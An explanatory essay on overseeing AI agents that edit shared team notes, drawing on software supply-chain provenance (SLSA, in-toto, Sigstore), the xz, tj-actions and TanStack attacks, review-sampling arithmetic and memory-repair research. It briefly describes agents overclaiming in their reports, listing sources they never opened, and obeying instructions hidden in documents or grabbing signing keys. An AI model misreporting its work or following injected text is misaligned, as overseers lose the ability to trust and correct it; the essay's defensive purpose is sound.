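That lets people focus their limited attention where it matters. Each page of test results could have a named person who watches it, receives only the changes to numbers and other facts, and checks them against the lab sheet before accepting them. Reverting is nearly as easy in Git as on Wikipedia, so this person can undo a doubtful change first and ask about it afterwards, as Wikipedia's patrollers do. If a batch of 500 edits changes 30 numbers and each takes two minutes to check, the review takes an hour.

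## What software supply-chain provenance teaches

A colleague checking 30 changed numbers would work faster with a reliable record of how the agent arrived at each one. Software developers have spent years designing such records because most people run programs that somebody else built.

A build turns a program's human-readable source code into a package, which a registry such as npm (for JavaScript) delivers to users. Reviewing the source doesn't protect users if someone tampers with a later step. SLSA (Supply-chain Levels for Software Artifacts), an industry standard for securing these steps, lists real cases. In the SolarWinds attack, intruders broke into the build system and made it add malicious code to every build. In another case, an attacker published a version of the browser extension The Great Suspender that didn't match its public source code.

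When an agent edits a shared note, its session corresponds to the build in a software supply chain. The session turns a request and some sources into a changed page, and the colleagues who rely on that page did not see the process.

### What an attestation contains

An attestation is a signed statement by a named party about how a file or version came about. A widely used format comes from in-toto, an open-source project. in-toto's *Statement layer specification* defines four fields:

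- `_type` gives the version of the format.
- `subject` lists the files that the statement is about, each with a name and a hash.
- `predicateType` names the kind of statement, so that software knows how to read the rest.
- `predicate` holds the statement itself.

An outer envelope carries the signature. If someone attaches the attestation to a different file, the hash doesn't match, and if someone edits the statement, signature verification fails.

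For software builds, the predicate usually follows SLSA's format. VirtusLab's *Build Provenance and Attestations* explains that one half of the format describes the build's type, external settings, platform settings and dependencies, while the other identifies the builder and the particular run. VirtusLab warns readers to treat the format as "an exchange contract, not as evidence generation". Anyone can fill in the fields, so the predicate's value depends on where the entries come from.

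One attestation usually covers one step. in-toto's maintainers explain on SLSA's website that their framework also defines how to check a whole process. The project's owner signs a layout that lists the required steps, who may carry out each one, and which files each step may use and produce. Whoever carries out a step signs a record of the files' hashes before and after it. The user's software then checks that an authorised key signed every record and that the files leaving one step match those entering the next.

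A team could write an in-toto layout for its notes with the steps "edit", "check" and "merge". If the hash in the checker's record differs from the merged page's hash, the page changed after the check. in-toto's *Specifications* lists the layout rules and the newer attestation format as separate documents, both at stable version 1.0, and says a future version will combine them.

### How SLSA grades builds and repositories

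SLSA turns these ideas into levels. SLSA's *Build* has three above zero:

| Level | Requirement | Effort needed to fake the record |
|---|---|---|
| Build 1 | A record of how the build happened | "Trivial to bypass or forge" |
| Build 2 | A hosted platform creates and signs the record | A deliberate attack, though perhaps an easy one |
| Build 3 | The platform also isolates builds from each other and from the signing key | More than most attackers can manage |

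Version 1.2, which SLSA (2025) announced in November 2025, added a second set of levels for repositories. These are closer to what a team with shared notes needs. SLSA's *Source* defines them:

| Level | Requirement |
|---|---|
| Source 1 | Keep the files under version control |
| Source 2 | Preserve the history, and have the host issue a signed record for each new version |
| Source 3 | Have the host enforce the organisation's own rules and record that it did |
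| Source 4 | Have two trusted people agree to every change |

Source 2 forbids force-pushes and requires the host to log every movement of a branch, with the time and the person responsible. Each guarantee applies only from the day its control starts. If an administrator switches off a rule for an afternoon, the guarantee restarts from the next version.

The standard also distinguishes a "trusted person" from a "trusted robot", which is automation whose identity and code no single person can influence. An organisation may let such a robot skip review. Few agents built on language models should get that exception, because hidden instructions in a single document, or a false complaint in a project file, may change what they do.

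### How Sigstore signs without a stored key

A private key that somebody keeps for years can leak. Sigstore, a free signing service, replaces it with one that lasts a few minutes:

1. The signer's software creates a new pair of keys.
2. The signer logs in with an existing account, and the login provider issues a token that confirms the identity. An automated build gets its token from the build platform.
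3. Sigstore's certificate authority, Fulcio, checks the token and issues a certificate that ties the public key to that identity for ten minutes.
4. The software signs the file or attestation and discards the private key.
5. Sigstore's public log, Rekor, records the signature and the time.

Anyone can later check that the signature was made during those ten minutes. Account owners can also search the log for signatures they didn't make, much as website owners do with Certificate Transparency.

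### The xz backdoor: a maintainer nobody suspected

xz is a compression tool on which nearly 30,000 Debian and Ubuntu packages depended, according to *Human-Certified Module Repositories for the AI Age* (2026). *Timeline of the xz open source attack* (2024) describes how someone using the name Jia Tan began sending harmless patches in October 2021. Other accounts, probably fakes, complained about slow progress and pressed Lasse Collin, who maintained xz as an unpaid hobby, to hand over some control. By the end of 2022, Jia Tan could commit directly.

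In February 2024, Jia Tan hid a back door in test files for xz and published version 5.6.0. The release contained a modified build script, missing from the repository, that unpacked the hidden code. The programmer Andres Freund noticed that failed remote logins took 0.8 seconds instead of 0.3 and investigated. He warned the public on 29 March in *backdoor in upstream xz/liblzma leading to ssh server compromise* (Freund, 2024), before most Linux distributions had included the new version outside pre-releases.

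Checking signatures would not have helped. Liguori (2024), replying to Freund on the same mailing list, pointed out that the attacker clearly had the signing key. *Human-Certified Module Repositories for the AI Age* argues that a public log of signatures would have made the attack much harder to hide. This seems doubtful because the log would have shown a real maintainer signing a real release.

Build provenance could have exposed the extra script if Linux distributions had accepted only releases that a trusted platform built from the public repository. But this rule would also have rejected many legitimate projects. *On the critical path to implant backdoors* (2024) explains that C programmers commonly assemble slightly modified release files on their own computers. Of roughly 61 important Debian packages, only 10 relied directly on the file that the hosting service generates from the repository.

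Jia Tan could also have adapted by committing the script to the repository, where most of the back door already was. Every record would then have been accurate. *Build Code is Still Code* (2026) proposes isolating the phases of a build from each other, which would have kept the hidden code out of the finished library even then.

Two-person review, as in Source 4, would have required someone else to approve the test files, but they were binary files that no reviewer could read, and xz had always had such files. Another of Jia Tan's changes that month disabled a check for a security feature with a subtle typo. Git lists Collin as the committer, and the best guess in the timeline is that he missed the typo. A second reader could just as easily miss a wrong digit in a cleanup edit to a knowledge base.

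### tj-actions: version labels that moved

GitHub Actions is a service that automates tests and releases, and tj-actions/changed-files is an add-on that lists changed files. More than 23,000 repositories used the add-on, according to Unit 42's *GitHub Actions Supply Chain Attack* (2025). Many specified its version with a Git tag, such as v39.

In March 2025 an attacker compromised another add-on and used it to steal a login token. The attacker disguised a malicious commit as one from renovate[bot], a program that updates dependencies, and added it to one of the bot's genuine pull requests. The project's settings caused the pull request to be merged automatically. The attacker then moved the existing tags to the malicious commit. Bachmeyer (2025), on the oss-security mailing list, quotes a count of 361 tags.

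Any project that used a tag now ran code that printed its passwords and keys to its logs. In an alert about the two compromised add-ons, the US cybersecurity agency CISA (2025) told affected organisations to replace every exposed secret immediately.

The attacker moved existing tags, which Source 2 requires the host to prevent. That rule would have stopped most of the damage, provided the stolen token couldn't disable it. Projects that specified a full commit ID instead of a tag kept running the old code. Build provenance did not apply because users ran the files directly from the repository.

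Review could have stopped the commit earlier. Source 4 requires approval of the final version, so a commit that someone adds to a pull request needs approval too. But many projects exempt their update bots, and an exemption that relies on the displayed author name would have let this commit through. A team that lets an agent merge routine edits should tie that permission to the agent's login.

Unit 42 also found that GitHub's audit log leaves out tag changes for organisations on the free plan. A small team that uses a tag to mark the last checked version of a page may be on that plan, in which case the log wouldn't show whether an agent had moved the tag.

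### TanStack: malicious packages with valid papers

On 11 May 2026, attackers published 84 malicious versions of 42 packages from TanStack, a family of JavaScript libraries. InfoQ's *TanStack Details Sophisticated npm Supply Chain Attack That Compromised 42 Packages* (2026) reports that this took six minutes. Every version carried a valid attestation. In its analysis of the attack, SLSA (2026) describes three steps:

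1. The attacker proposed a change from a separate copy of the repository. A badly configured job ran the proposed code with the project's own permissions, before anyone had approved it.
2. That code planted files in a cache, a store of reusable files that the release job would later load.
3. When the release job ran, the planted code searched the machine's memory for the job's identity token, presented it to Fulcio and published the packages.

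The attestations accurately named the expected repository, release job and builder, so a user who checked each field would have found nothing wrong. Two-person review wouldn't have helped either, because the attacker never needed to merge anything.

According to SLSA, a platform that met Build 3 would have prevented the attack, and npm's provenance reaches only Build 2. SLSA has an interest in that conclusion, but it follows from the text of the standard, which forbids both the poisoned cache and the exposed signing identity. But Build 3 doesn't establish that the source code is harmless. On GitHub, developers currently reach Build 3 by using a shared release job, which moves their trust to whoever controls that job.

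A much simpler check, an alert for any package published by a failed job, would have caught the packages within minutes. Both jobs that published them had ended with the status "failure". The platform had recorded this status, but the attestations did not include it.

*Disrupting supply chain attacks on npm and GitHub Actions* (Ose and Steindler, 2026) described the defences that GitHub had added by July, but these defences did not stop the attacks. *OpenAPI React Query Codegen Compromised in Mini Shai-Hulud npm Supply Chain Attack* (Socket, 2026) reported ten more malicious versions in August, all with valid provenance. *Attackers Abuse npm Trusted Publishing in GHAPPIER Campaign* (Mascellino, 2026) reported another malicious package with valid provenance in September.

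### Origin is not correctness

SLSA's analysis warns that "a signed artifact is not necessarily a trustworthy one". Like Git's edit history, an attestation shows where a file came from and how it was produced, not whether it is correct. A perfect attestation for the tidy-up would prove which agent changed the page and at whose request, but the page would still say "2 of 20".

A good provenance record for one file doesn't cover the files that file was based on. SLSA grades a package separately from its dependencies. Similarly, an agent's summary could have a flawless provenance record even if the page it summarizes has none.

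The record is still worth having, because a program can apply rules to it. That requires entries that the agent can't make up.

### An attestation for one edit to a note

Suppose a small program, here called the recorder, stands between the agent and the repository. It runs under its own account, hands files to the agent, takes back the edited page and signs a statement. For the tidy-up, the statement might look like this, with invented names and shortened hashes:

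```
type:             in-toto Statement, version 1
subject:          results.md, sha256 b81e (after the edit)
predicate type:   note edit, version 1
predicate:
  before:         results.md, sha256 47c0
  requester:      m.ortiz
  request:        sha256 9d3a (text stored separately)
  agent:          notes-agent 3.1
  model:          provider and model name
  files read:     results.md, sha256 47c0
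  reason:         "improve formatting"
  facts changed:  none
  approver:       none
signed by:        recorder, 14:09
```

A real one would use the JSON data format, with web addresses as the names of the types. The entries come from different places:

| Field | Where the entry comes from | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Page before and after | Observed: the recorder hashes both versions | Whether either version is right |
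| Requester | Observed: the login that started the session | Whether somebody else was using the login |
| Request | Observed: the text that reached the agent | What the requester had in mind |
| Agent | Observed, if the team's own server starts it | What the program does internally |
| Model | Observed, if requests to the model pass through the team's server; otherwise reported by the agent program | Whether the provider has altered the model under the same name |
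| Files read | Observed, if the agent can get files only from the recorder | Whether the model used what it read |
| Reason | Reported by the agent | Whether it is true |
| Facts changed | Reported by the agent | Whether it is true |
| Approver | Observed: the login that approved this version | Whether that person read the changes |

In this example, "facts changed: none" is false, but the agent may not have lied. If it miscopied the 4 as a 2 without noticing, the same mistake would make both the page and its honest report wrong. The recorder can also fail, but seldom for the same reason at the same time, so comparing its record with the agent's report may expose the error.

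The difference is clearest in the "files read" entry. In the tests of overclaiming, agents' reports of incomplete reviews tended to mislead. An agent that wrote this entry itself might list the lab sheet without having opened it, because a careful editor would have. The recorder lists only the results page. A simple rule could then block the edit by requiring that, when a number changes, the sheet linked beside it is among the files read. A second rule could reject any edit whose "before" hash differs from the current page's hash, which would stop an agent from saving an old copy over a colleague's work.

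SLSA makes the same distinction for builds. At Build 2, a build may report the hash of its own output and some optional details, but the platform must supply the rest. At Build 3, the platform must generate or verify every field except the output's name and hash. *From 0 to SLSA Level 3*, a conference talk, suggests testing this by asking whether an attacker who has taken over a build could still obtain a trusted attestation. For notes, a team can ask the same about an agent that has just obeyed instructions hidden in a document. The agent can leave that document out if it writes its own list of files, but not if the recorder keeps the list.

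The signing key should be kept on a machine where the agent can't run commands. TanStack's release job held its identity token in the memory of a machine where the attacker's code was running. An agent that can run commands on the recorder's machine might be able to get the signing key in the same way. The agent also shouldn't have unrestricted internet access, because it could then read pages that the recorder doesn't log.

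Build 3's rule that one build must not influence the next doesn't carry over to a knowledge base, which exists so that one session can influence the next. A team can't isolate its agents from the notes, so it needs to know which notes they read. If the count of 2 turns out to be wrong, a search for b81e under "files read" finds every later edit by a session that had opened that version, including the plan for the next batch of tests.

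Software projects can also detect a poisoned build by having independent parties rebuild the package from the same source and compare the results. This works for only some notes. An agent that tidies the same note twice will probably word something differently, so the hashes won't match even if nothing is wrong. But if an ordinary script generates a table of results from lab sheets, anyone can rerun it and compare the tables exactly. For pages that consist mainly of counts, this check is better evidence than an attestation.

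### Keys, workload, privacy and misleading badges

Signing adds a secret that the team has to protect. Sigstore removes the stored key but still relies on tokens that can be stolen, and the TanStack attacker needed only a few minutes with one. A team whose notes stay in-house can keep one key on a server that no agent can log in to. Sigstore is more useful when outsiders need to check the signatures.

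The upper levels also take a lot of work. SLSA says Build 3 usually requires significant changes to a build platform. Source 4 would be harder still on a wiki that agents maintain. Only trusted people count under its rule, so an edit that an agent submits under its own account needs two human reviewers. At two minutes per edit for each reviewer, a batch of 500 edits would take a combined 33 hours or so, while reviewing only the 30 changed numbers would take two. A small team should have the recorder cover every edit automatically and require human approval only for changes of fact. It can also borrow SLSA's summary attestation, in which one trusted program checks all the records for a version and signs the result, so nobody else has to repeat the checks.

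Requests to agents can contain customers' names, complaints about colleagues or passwords pasted by accident. Storing only a hash of the request in the attestation helps, but anyone can hash a likely phrase such as "tidy this page" and see whether it matches. Adding a long random string to the request before hashing, and keeping that string with the private copy of the request, prevents people from confirming such guesses.

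Rekor is unsuitable for private notes because its entries are public and permanent. SLSA accepts a timestamping service where publication isn't appropriate. It also allows deletion from a repository for legal or privacy reasons, preferably only when an administrator and a second trusted person both agree. It recommends logging that something was removed. Deleting text from Git history changes the ID of every later commit, which is a strong reason to store requests somewhere else from the start.

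False confidence is the hardest drawback to control. After the TanStack attack, several reports described the malicious packages as having valid Build 3 attestations. The packages had reached only Build 2, and neither level covers what a package does. If people who write about security misread these labels, colleagues who glance at a wiki page will too. A green tick labelled "provenance verified" would make "2 of 20" look more reliable to them.

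A plain notice such as "Last edited by an agent. Nobody has approved this version." avoids this. Whoever approves the page should record what they checked, such as "counts compared with the lab sheet", and the hash of that version. The next edit changes the hash, so the page is marked as unapproved again.

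## Whether anyone looks in time and can undo the damage

The records and checks described so far are useful only if somebody acts on them before the error spreads. Suppose the team needs 40 working samples for its next batch of tests. At the recorded failure rate of 10% it would order 45, but at the true rate of 20% it needs 50. If a colleague finds the altered count before the order goes out, restoring one line solves the problem. Once the order has gone out, the team can expect only about 36 working samples, even if someone corrects the page.

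### The arithmetic of sampling

Reading 500 edits at two minutes each takes nearly 17 hours, so most teams will read only some of them. Suppose five of the 500 are bad and a reviewer reads a random tenth. The reviewer has a 90% chance of missing each bad edit, and a 59% chance (0.9⁵) of missing all five.

The reviewer may also read a bad edit without noticing the error. If *r* is the share of edits reviewed, *d* the chance of noticing the error in a bad edit, and *b* the number of bad edits, then:

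P(at least one caught) = 1 − (1 − *r* × *d*)ᵇ

| Share reviewed | At least one caught if the reviewer notices every error | At least one caught if the reviewer notices one in three | Bad edits left in the second case, on average |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 41% | 16% | 4.8 |
| 25% | 76% | 35% | 4.6 |
| 50% | 97% | 60% | 4.2 |
| 100% | 100% | 87% | 3.3 |

Reviewing a random sample of edits is therefore a poor way to remove errors, but it is a better way to find out that an agent is unreliable, after which the team can check the rest of its work. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (Bodkin, Sokhansanj and Hadfield, 2026) calculates how many random audits it takes to find at least one failure. If 5% of the work is faulty, 14 audits give a 50% chance, 45 give 90% and 90 give 99%. By the same formula, if an agent gets 1% of its edits wrong, the team would need to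 review 230 edits for a 90% chance of finding an error, or 690 if the reviewer notices only one error in three.

### How well people notice a model's errors

It is realistic to expect reviewers to catch one error in three. PcMed Project's *Do Physicians Correctly Identify Errors in AI Generated Responses* summarises a 2025 simulation by Biro and colleagues, in which 20 primary care physicians edited AI-written replies to patients. Four of the 18 drafts contained errors. The physicians missed two-thirds of these on average, and only one corrected all four, yet 90% of the physicians called the drafts trustworthy.

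The altered count may be even harder to catch, because the reviewer has to open another document to see the error. *Is That Clear?* (Zheng, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) reports a pilot study in which 21 people saw an assistant's recommendations with planted mistakes. Six people noticed a recommendation that broke a stated requirement, but only one noticed a claim that contradicted its source. The main experiment, with 180 people, used only broken requirements. Half the participants first answered two clarifying questions from the assistant. They then spent less time than the others checking its answers and accepted more of the faulty ones unchanged, especially when the mistake was in something the assistant had asked about. Reviewers may therefore check test results less carefully if an agent has asked them whether to present those results as bullets or a table.

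Reviewers can't rely on their own confidence either. In *Looks Fine to Me* (2026), 36 people did programming tasks with an agent and were often highly confident even when they missed its silent defects. *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight* (2026) tested a display that spelled out the task's requirements and the agent's assumptions. People using it found errors faster and felt more confident, but were not meaningfully more accurate.

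Experts can also get a judgement wrong that they would otherwise get right if they see the machine's answer first. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI in clinical reasoning, describes an experiment by Dratsch and colleagues in which 27 radiologists rated mammograms with suggested ratings they believed came from an AI. When the suggestion was wrong, the share of correct ratings fell from 79.7% to 19.8% among inexperienced readers and from 82.3% to 45.5% among very experienced ones. A colleague checking the failure count should therefore read the lab sheet before the page.

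Human review works much better in some settings. According to *For the record*, a review of voice tools for clinical notes, human checking cut clinically significant errors in speech-recognition notes from 63.6% to 7.8%. In *Large Language Model Assistant for Emergency Department Discharge Documentation*, one AI draft described a splint and a dressing that nobody had applied, and five of six physicians removed them. Misheard words and invented procedures are probably easier for a reader who knows the subject to spot than a wrong number, because "2 of 20" looks as plausible as "4 of 20".

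### Why few reverts may not mean few errors

When agents produce more edits, reviewers also have less time for each one. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) studied 802 developers at a software company that set out in June 2025 to double its output of pull requests with AI. The average developer's monthly pull requests rose from 21.2 in early 2025 to 44.3 in April 2026. The number of reviewers grew more slowly, so each reviewer's load doubled. The share of pull requests that a person reviewed fell from 89% to 68%, and the share with a written comment from a human reviewer fell from about 39% to 21%. The share that received automated AI review rose from about 19% to 84%.

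Even so, the share of pull requests that reverted earlier work fell slightly. He and colleagues take this as evidence against a sudden drop in quality, which is reasonable. It says much less about errors that nobody noticed, because developers only revert problems that somebody has found. Growth in volume also dilutes the share. In their estimates for April 2026, reverts per developer had grown 1.4 times while all pull requests had grown 1.8 times. An invented example shows how the share can fall while the work gets worse:

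| | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Edits a month | 1,000 | 2,000 |
| Bad edits | 20 | 60 |
| Bad edits that somebody notices and reverts | 10 | 15 |
| Share of edits reverted | 1.0% | 0.75% |
| Bad edits left in place | 10 | 45 |

The share is even weaker evidence for notes, because an error such as a wrong failure count causes no visible fault on the page, while faulty software may crash or fail a test.

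Comments are an unreliable sign of review too. In *These Aren't the Reviews You're Looking For*, Duma, Wróblewski and colleagues (2026) found that most AI-generated pull requests on GitHub got no review, and that agents did most of the reviewing on the rest. The people who took part often gave the agent instructions rather than judging its work. *On Autopilot?* (2026) found that work made with AI by people with little ownership of a project got approved faster and with less scrutiny than work from core members.

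### Random samples, ranked queues and approval in advance

A ranked queue puts the edits most likely to be harmful first. The checks on numbers and sources can set the order. For example, an edit could go near the top if it changes a count and the agent never opened the lab sheet. If four of the five bad edits are among the top 50, a reviewer who notices one error in three has an 80% chance of catching at least one, compared with 16% if the 50 were chosen at random. Few developers appear to work this way. *Level Up! AI-Driven Challenges and Adaptations to Code Review Practices* (2026) reports a survey in which 25% used AI to decide which changes within their reviews deserved attention, and 13% used it to choose between pull requests.

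A risk ranking detects only the kinds of error it was designed to detect, so a team that reviews only the top of the queue won't learn what the ranking misses. Bodkin and colleagues therefore recommend choosing some audits by risk and some at random. A team with time for 50 reviews might take 40 from the top of the queue and 10 at random from the rest.

Both methods leave a bad edit in use until somebody reaches it. Approval in advance, as in Wikipedia's pending changes, avoids this because people and agents read only the approved version. But good edits have to wait too. If a retest finds five failures, colleagues will go on planning with the old count of four until somebody approves the new one. A long queue also pushes the approver to stop reading closely. It makes sense to reserve advance approval for changed facts and to check a sample of the other edits afterwards.

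*Auditing and Controlling AI Agent Actions in Spreadsheets* (2026) argues for involving people even earlier. In its study, 16 participants used an agent that let them inspect and change each step as it worked. They found errors that a review of the finished spreadsheet would have missed. The paper concludes that meaningful oversight requires taking part in decisions, and that better review afterwards is not enough. The study is too small to support such a broad conclusion, and a team could not follow 500 edits step by step. But for a few difficult jobs, such as merging two notes with conflicting counts, working alongside the agent is probably worth the time.

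### Why restoring the page may not be enough

If a colleague finds the wrong count two weeks later, `git revert` can undo the tidy-up with a new commit. But it undoes all 180 lines, and it stops with a conflict if somebody has since changed the same line, so correcting the one number by hand is easier.

The correction doesn't reach the plans, summaries and agent memories that already contain the wrong count. Zhao, Dai and colleagues (2026), in *MEMOREPAIR*, measured this problem in six agent memory systems. They deleted, corrected or replaced entries that the agents had used to create others, such as summaries and stored procedures. Afterwards, 69.8% to 94.3% of the derived entries were still available to the agents, and at least 92.4% of later actions used invalid information.

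### ChronoMem's plain-language undo

One remedy is to return an agent's whole memory to an earlier state. Su, Zuo and colleagues (2026), in *ChronoMem*, built a system that does this when a user asks in ordinary words:

1. Each time the agent writes to its memory, ChronoMem saves a snapshot of the whole memory and a short description of what changed.
2. When a user asks to "go back to before the Paris trip", it searches the descriptions twice, once for matching words and once for similar meaning.
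3. It combines the two rankings by giving each version a score of 1/(60 + rank) from each search and adding the scores.
4. A separate model reorders the best candidates and picks one.
5. ChronoMem restores that snapshot and removes all later versions from its history.

To test it, the researchers first let an agent take in a long series of conversations or updates. They then asked it to return to an earlier point and answer questions as if nothing later had happened. These are the ranges for three small open models on two collections, LoCoMo (an F1 score) and MemoryAgentBench (accuracy), both in per cent:

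| Method | LoCoMo | MemoryAgentBench |
|---|---|---|
| Ask the model to roll back, with its memory unchanged | 0.9–2.8 | 0.0–1.2 |
| Show it the full history and tell it to ignore later events | 13.5–20.6 | 14.9–24.7 |
| Search the memory for relevant entries | 19.4–28.9 | 31.0–35.5 |
| ChronoMem | 31.3–38.5 | 44.6–55.1 |

Newer models may be better at ignoring what they have read, but a team shouldn't count on it. After correcting the page, the team should start a new session with the corrected notes instead of telling the agent in the old session to forget the 2.

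ChronoMem is weakest at finding the right version. It ranked the right version first for only 20.5% of requests on LoCoMo and 33.4% on MemoryAgentBench. The right version was in its top five for 38.9% and 60.2% of requests, respectively, so a person should choose from a list before anything changes. Git users can avoid this problem by giving the exact commit ID.

Restoring everything is also the wrong remedy for shared notes, because it would discard two weeks of colleagues' good edits along with one bad number, and removing the later versions would weaken the audit trail. ChronoMem also does not undo actions outside the memory, such as an order the team has already sent.

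### Tracing what came from a bad entry

A more selective repair follows the error through the notes. Wang, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *From Faulty Memories to Corrected Actions*, developed such a method for agents whose software records which memories, claims and actions each step used. With a record of the files each session opened, a team could do the same for its notes:

1. List every version of the page with the wrong count, from the tidy-up to the correction. Later edits to other lines created further versions that also contain it.
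2. Find all the sessions that opened any of these versions, and the pages they then changed.
3. Repeat the search with those pages until it turns up nothing new.
4. Check whether each affected statement has enough support from other sources.
5. Withdraw the statements that don't, rebuild them from the corrected page, and check them before putting them back.

| Entry | What the check finds | What to do |
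|---|---|---|
| Summary that says "2 of 20" | It copied the wrong count | Withdraw and rewrite it |
| Plan to order 45 samples | It used the 10% failure rate | Withdraw and recalculate it |
| Decision to keep a supplier | It cites the failure rate and the price | Ask whether the price alone justifies it |
| Note on room temperatures | The agent opened the page but used another section | Keep it |
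| Order already sent | The error has left the repository | Contact the supplier |

The system should withdraw bad entries before rebuilding them, or agents will keep using them during the repair. In tests by Zhao and colleagues, the system restored only 45.1% of the entries it had marked for rebuilding after corrections in one collection, and 33.1% in the other. The record of links also has to be nearly complete. When the researchers removed 1% of the links, 17.7% of the affected entries stayed in use, because one missing link can hide an entry and everything derived from it.

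Wang and colleagues' method correctly answered 85.3% of 150 test cases, compared with 77.3% when a language model decided what to repair. But when they repeated the last request with the repaired memory, the failure returned in 26.6% of the repaired cases, compared with 12.1% for the model-led method. Rerunning most of the agent's steps cut their method's rate to 7.1% but took about four times as many model calls.

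Their check for other support is also lenient, because a plan that sets a destination and a budget survives if it cites one good source, even if that source supports only the destination. A person should therefore decide about the supplier. The team can also copy the repeat test by asking a fresh agent how many samples to order and checking whether it still gives 45.

### People, other models, or both

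The main argument for model reviewers is that they can read every edit. *A semi-autonomous multi-agent pipeline for high-energy astrophysics research with enforced provenance* (2026) compared several models as reviewers of scientific code with planted defects. Each model caught between 31 and 46 of the 47 defects that reached it, but also rejected between 0 and 40 of 69 good changes. The project chose GPT-5.6 Sol, which caught the most defects (46) but also rejected the most good changes (40). If it rejected good edits to notes at the same rate, it would send back about 287 of the 495 good edits in the example batch. That many rejections would be tolerable if an agent reworked the edits, but not if a person had to look at each one.

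A model can also approve a change even though its review names a defect. In *More Effort or a Different Model?* (2026), Anthropic's model Haiku, at a high effort setting, accepted 28 wrong software changes, and 16 of those reviews named the defect. Even when the verdict is "pass", a team should read the reviewer's comments or have a program search them for mentions of changed facts.

Models can miss the same errors, particularly when the text doesn't contain the knowledge needed to catch them. *The Specification as Quality Gate* (2026) planted bugs that were wrong only under the conventions of a field, such as how to count days in an insurance premium. Detection ranged from 0% to 100%, depending on how obscure the convention was and which family of models did the review. A reviewer from another family may help, but giving the reviewer the lab sheet probably helps more.

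People may know things that nobody wrote down, such as what happened in the lab that day, but their time is scarce and they miss errors too. Having both a person and a model check the work helps more when they miss different errors. Suppose the model catches 66% of errors, as the weakest model in the astrophysics test did, and the person catches a third. If they miss errors independently, together they catch 77%. If the person notices only errors that the model also notices, together they catch 66%, the same as the model alone.

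People can miss more mistakes when they see a model's opinion. *AI is Making People Worse at Spotting Mistakes* (Illingworth, 2026) reports on a study of 416 people by researchers at Stanford University and the UK AI Security Institute. People checking an AI's answers on their own caught 36.7% of its mistakes, while those with an AI assistant caught 20.6%. Overall accuracy hardly changed, because the assistant helped when the AI had been right. It is probably best for models to read everything and for people to check changed facts against the source before seeing the model's verdict.

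### What a named approver adds

Naming the person who approved an edit gives colleagues someone to ask about it and may make the approver more careful. Bodkin and colleagues cite a 1996 experiment by Mosier and colleagues, in which people who felt accountable for their decisions checked more and deferred less to automation. An agent has no stake in the outcome, so the approver should be a person even when models do most of the reading.

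That person also needs the power to reject edits. In the Kansas Press Association opinion piece *Catching AI's mistakes is a mental burden* (2026), a cognitive engineer repeats David Woods's 1985 warning that automation can take over the practical authority while a human keeps the responsibility. An approver who has to clear 500 edits by Friday is in this position. The team can then see from the name on the record whom to blame, but the name gives them little reason to trust the page.

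Approval has become a formality when the approver can't explain what they approved. About half of the pull requests at the company He and colleagues studied had a human approval with no comment. Some of those reviewers may have read carefully, but nobody can tell from the record. Bodkin and colleagues call approval without comprehension "meaningless" and propose interviews in which the people responsible explain selected work without help from AI. They designed the interviews for companies that develop advanced AI, where a failed interview would halt releases. A small team could pick three approved edits a month and ask each approver what changed and which source they opened. As in the original proposal, a poor answer shouldn't count against anyone in a performance review, or people will rehearse their answers.

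The team can also test how reliably the approver catches errors by putting ten altered counts into a review queue that doesn't feed into the real notes. The number caught gives a rough estimate of *d* in the sampling formula, since there are only ten cases. If the approver catches only three, the team should give them fewer edits to review or put the lab sheet beside each changed number, then run the test again.
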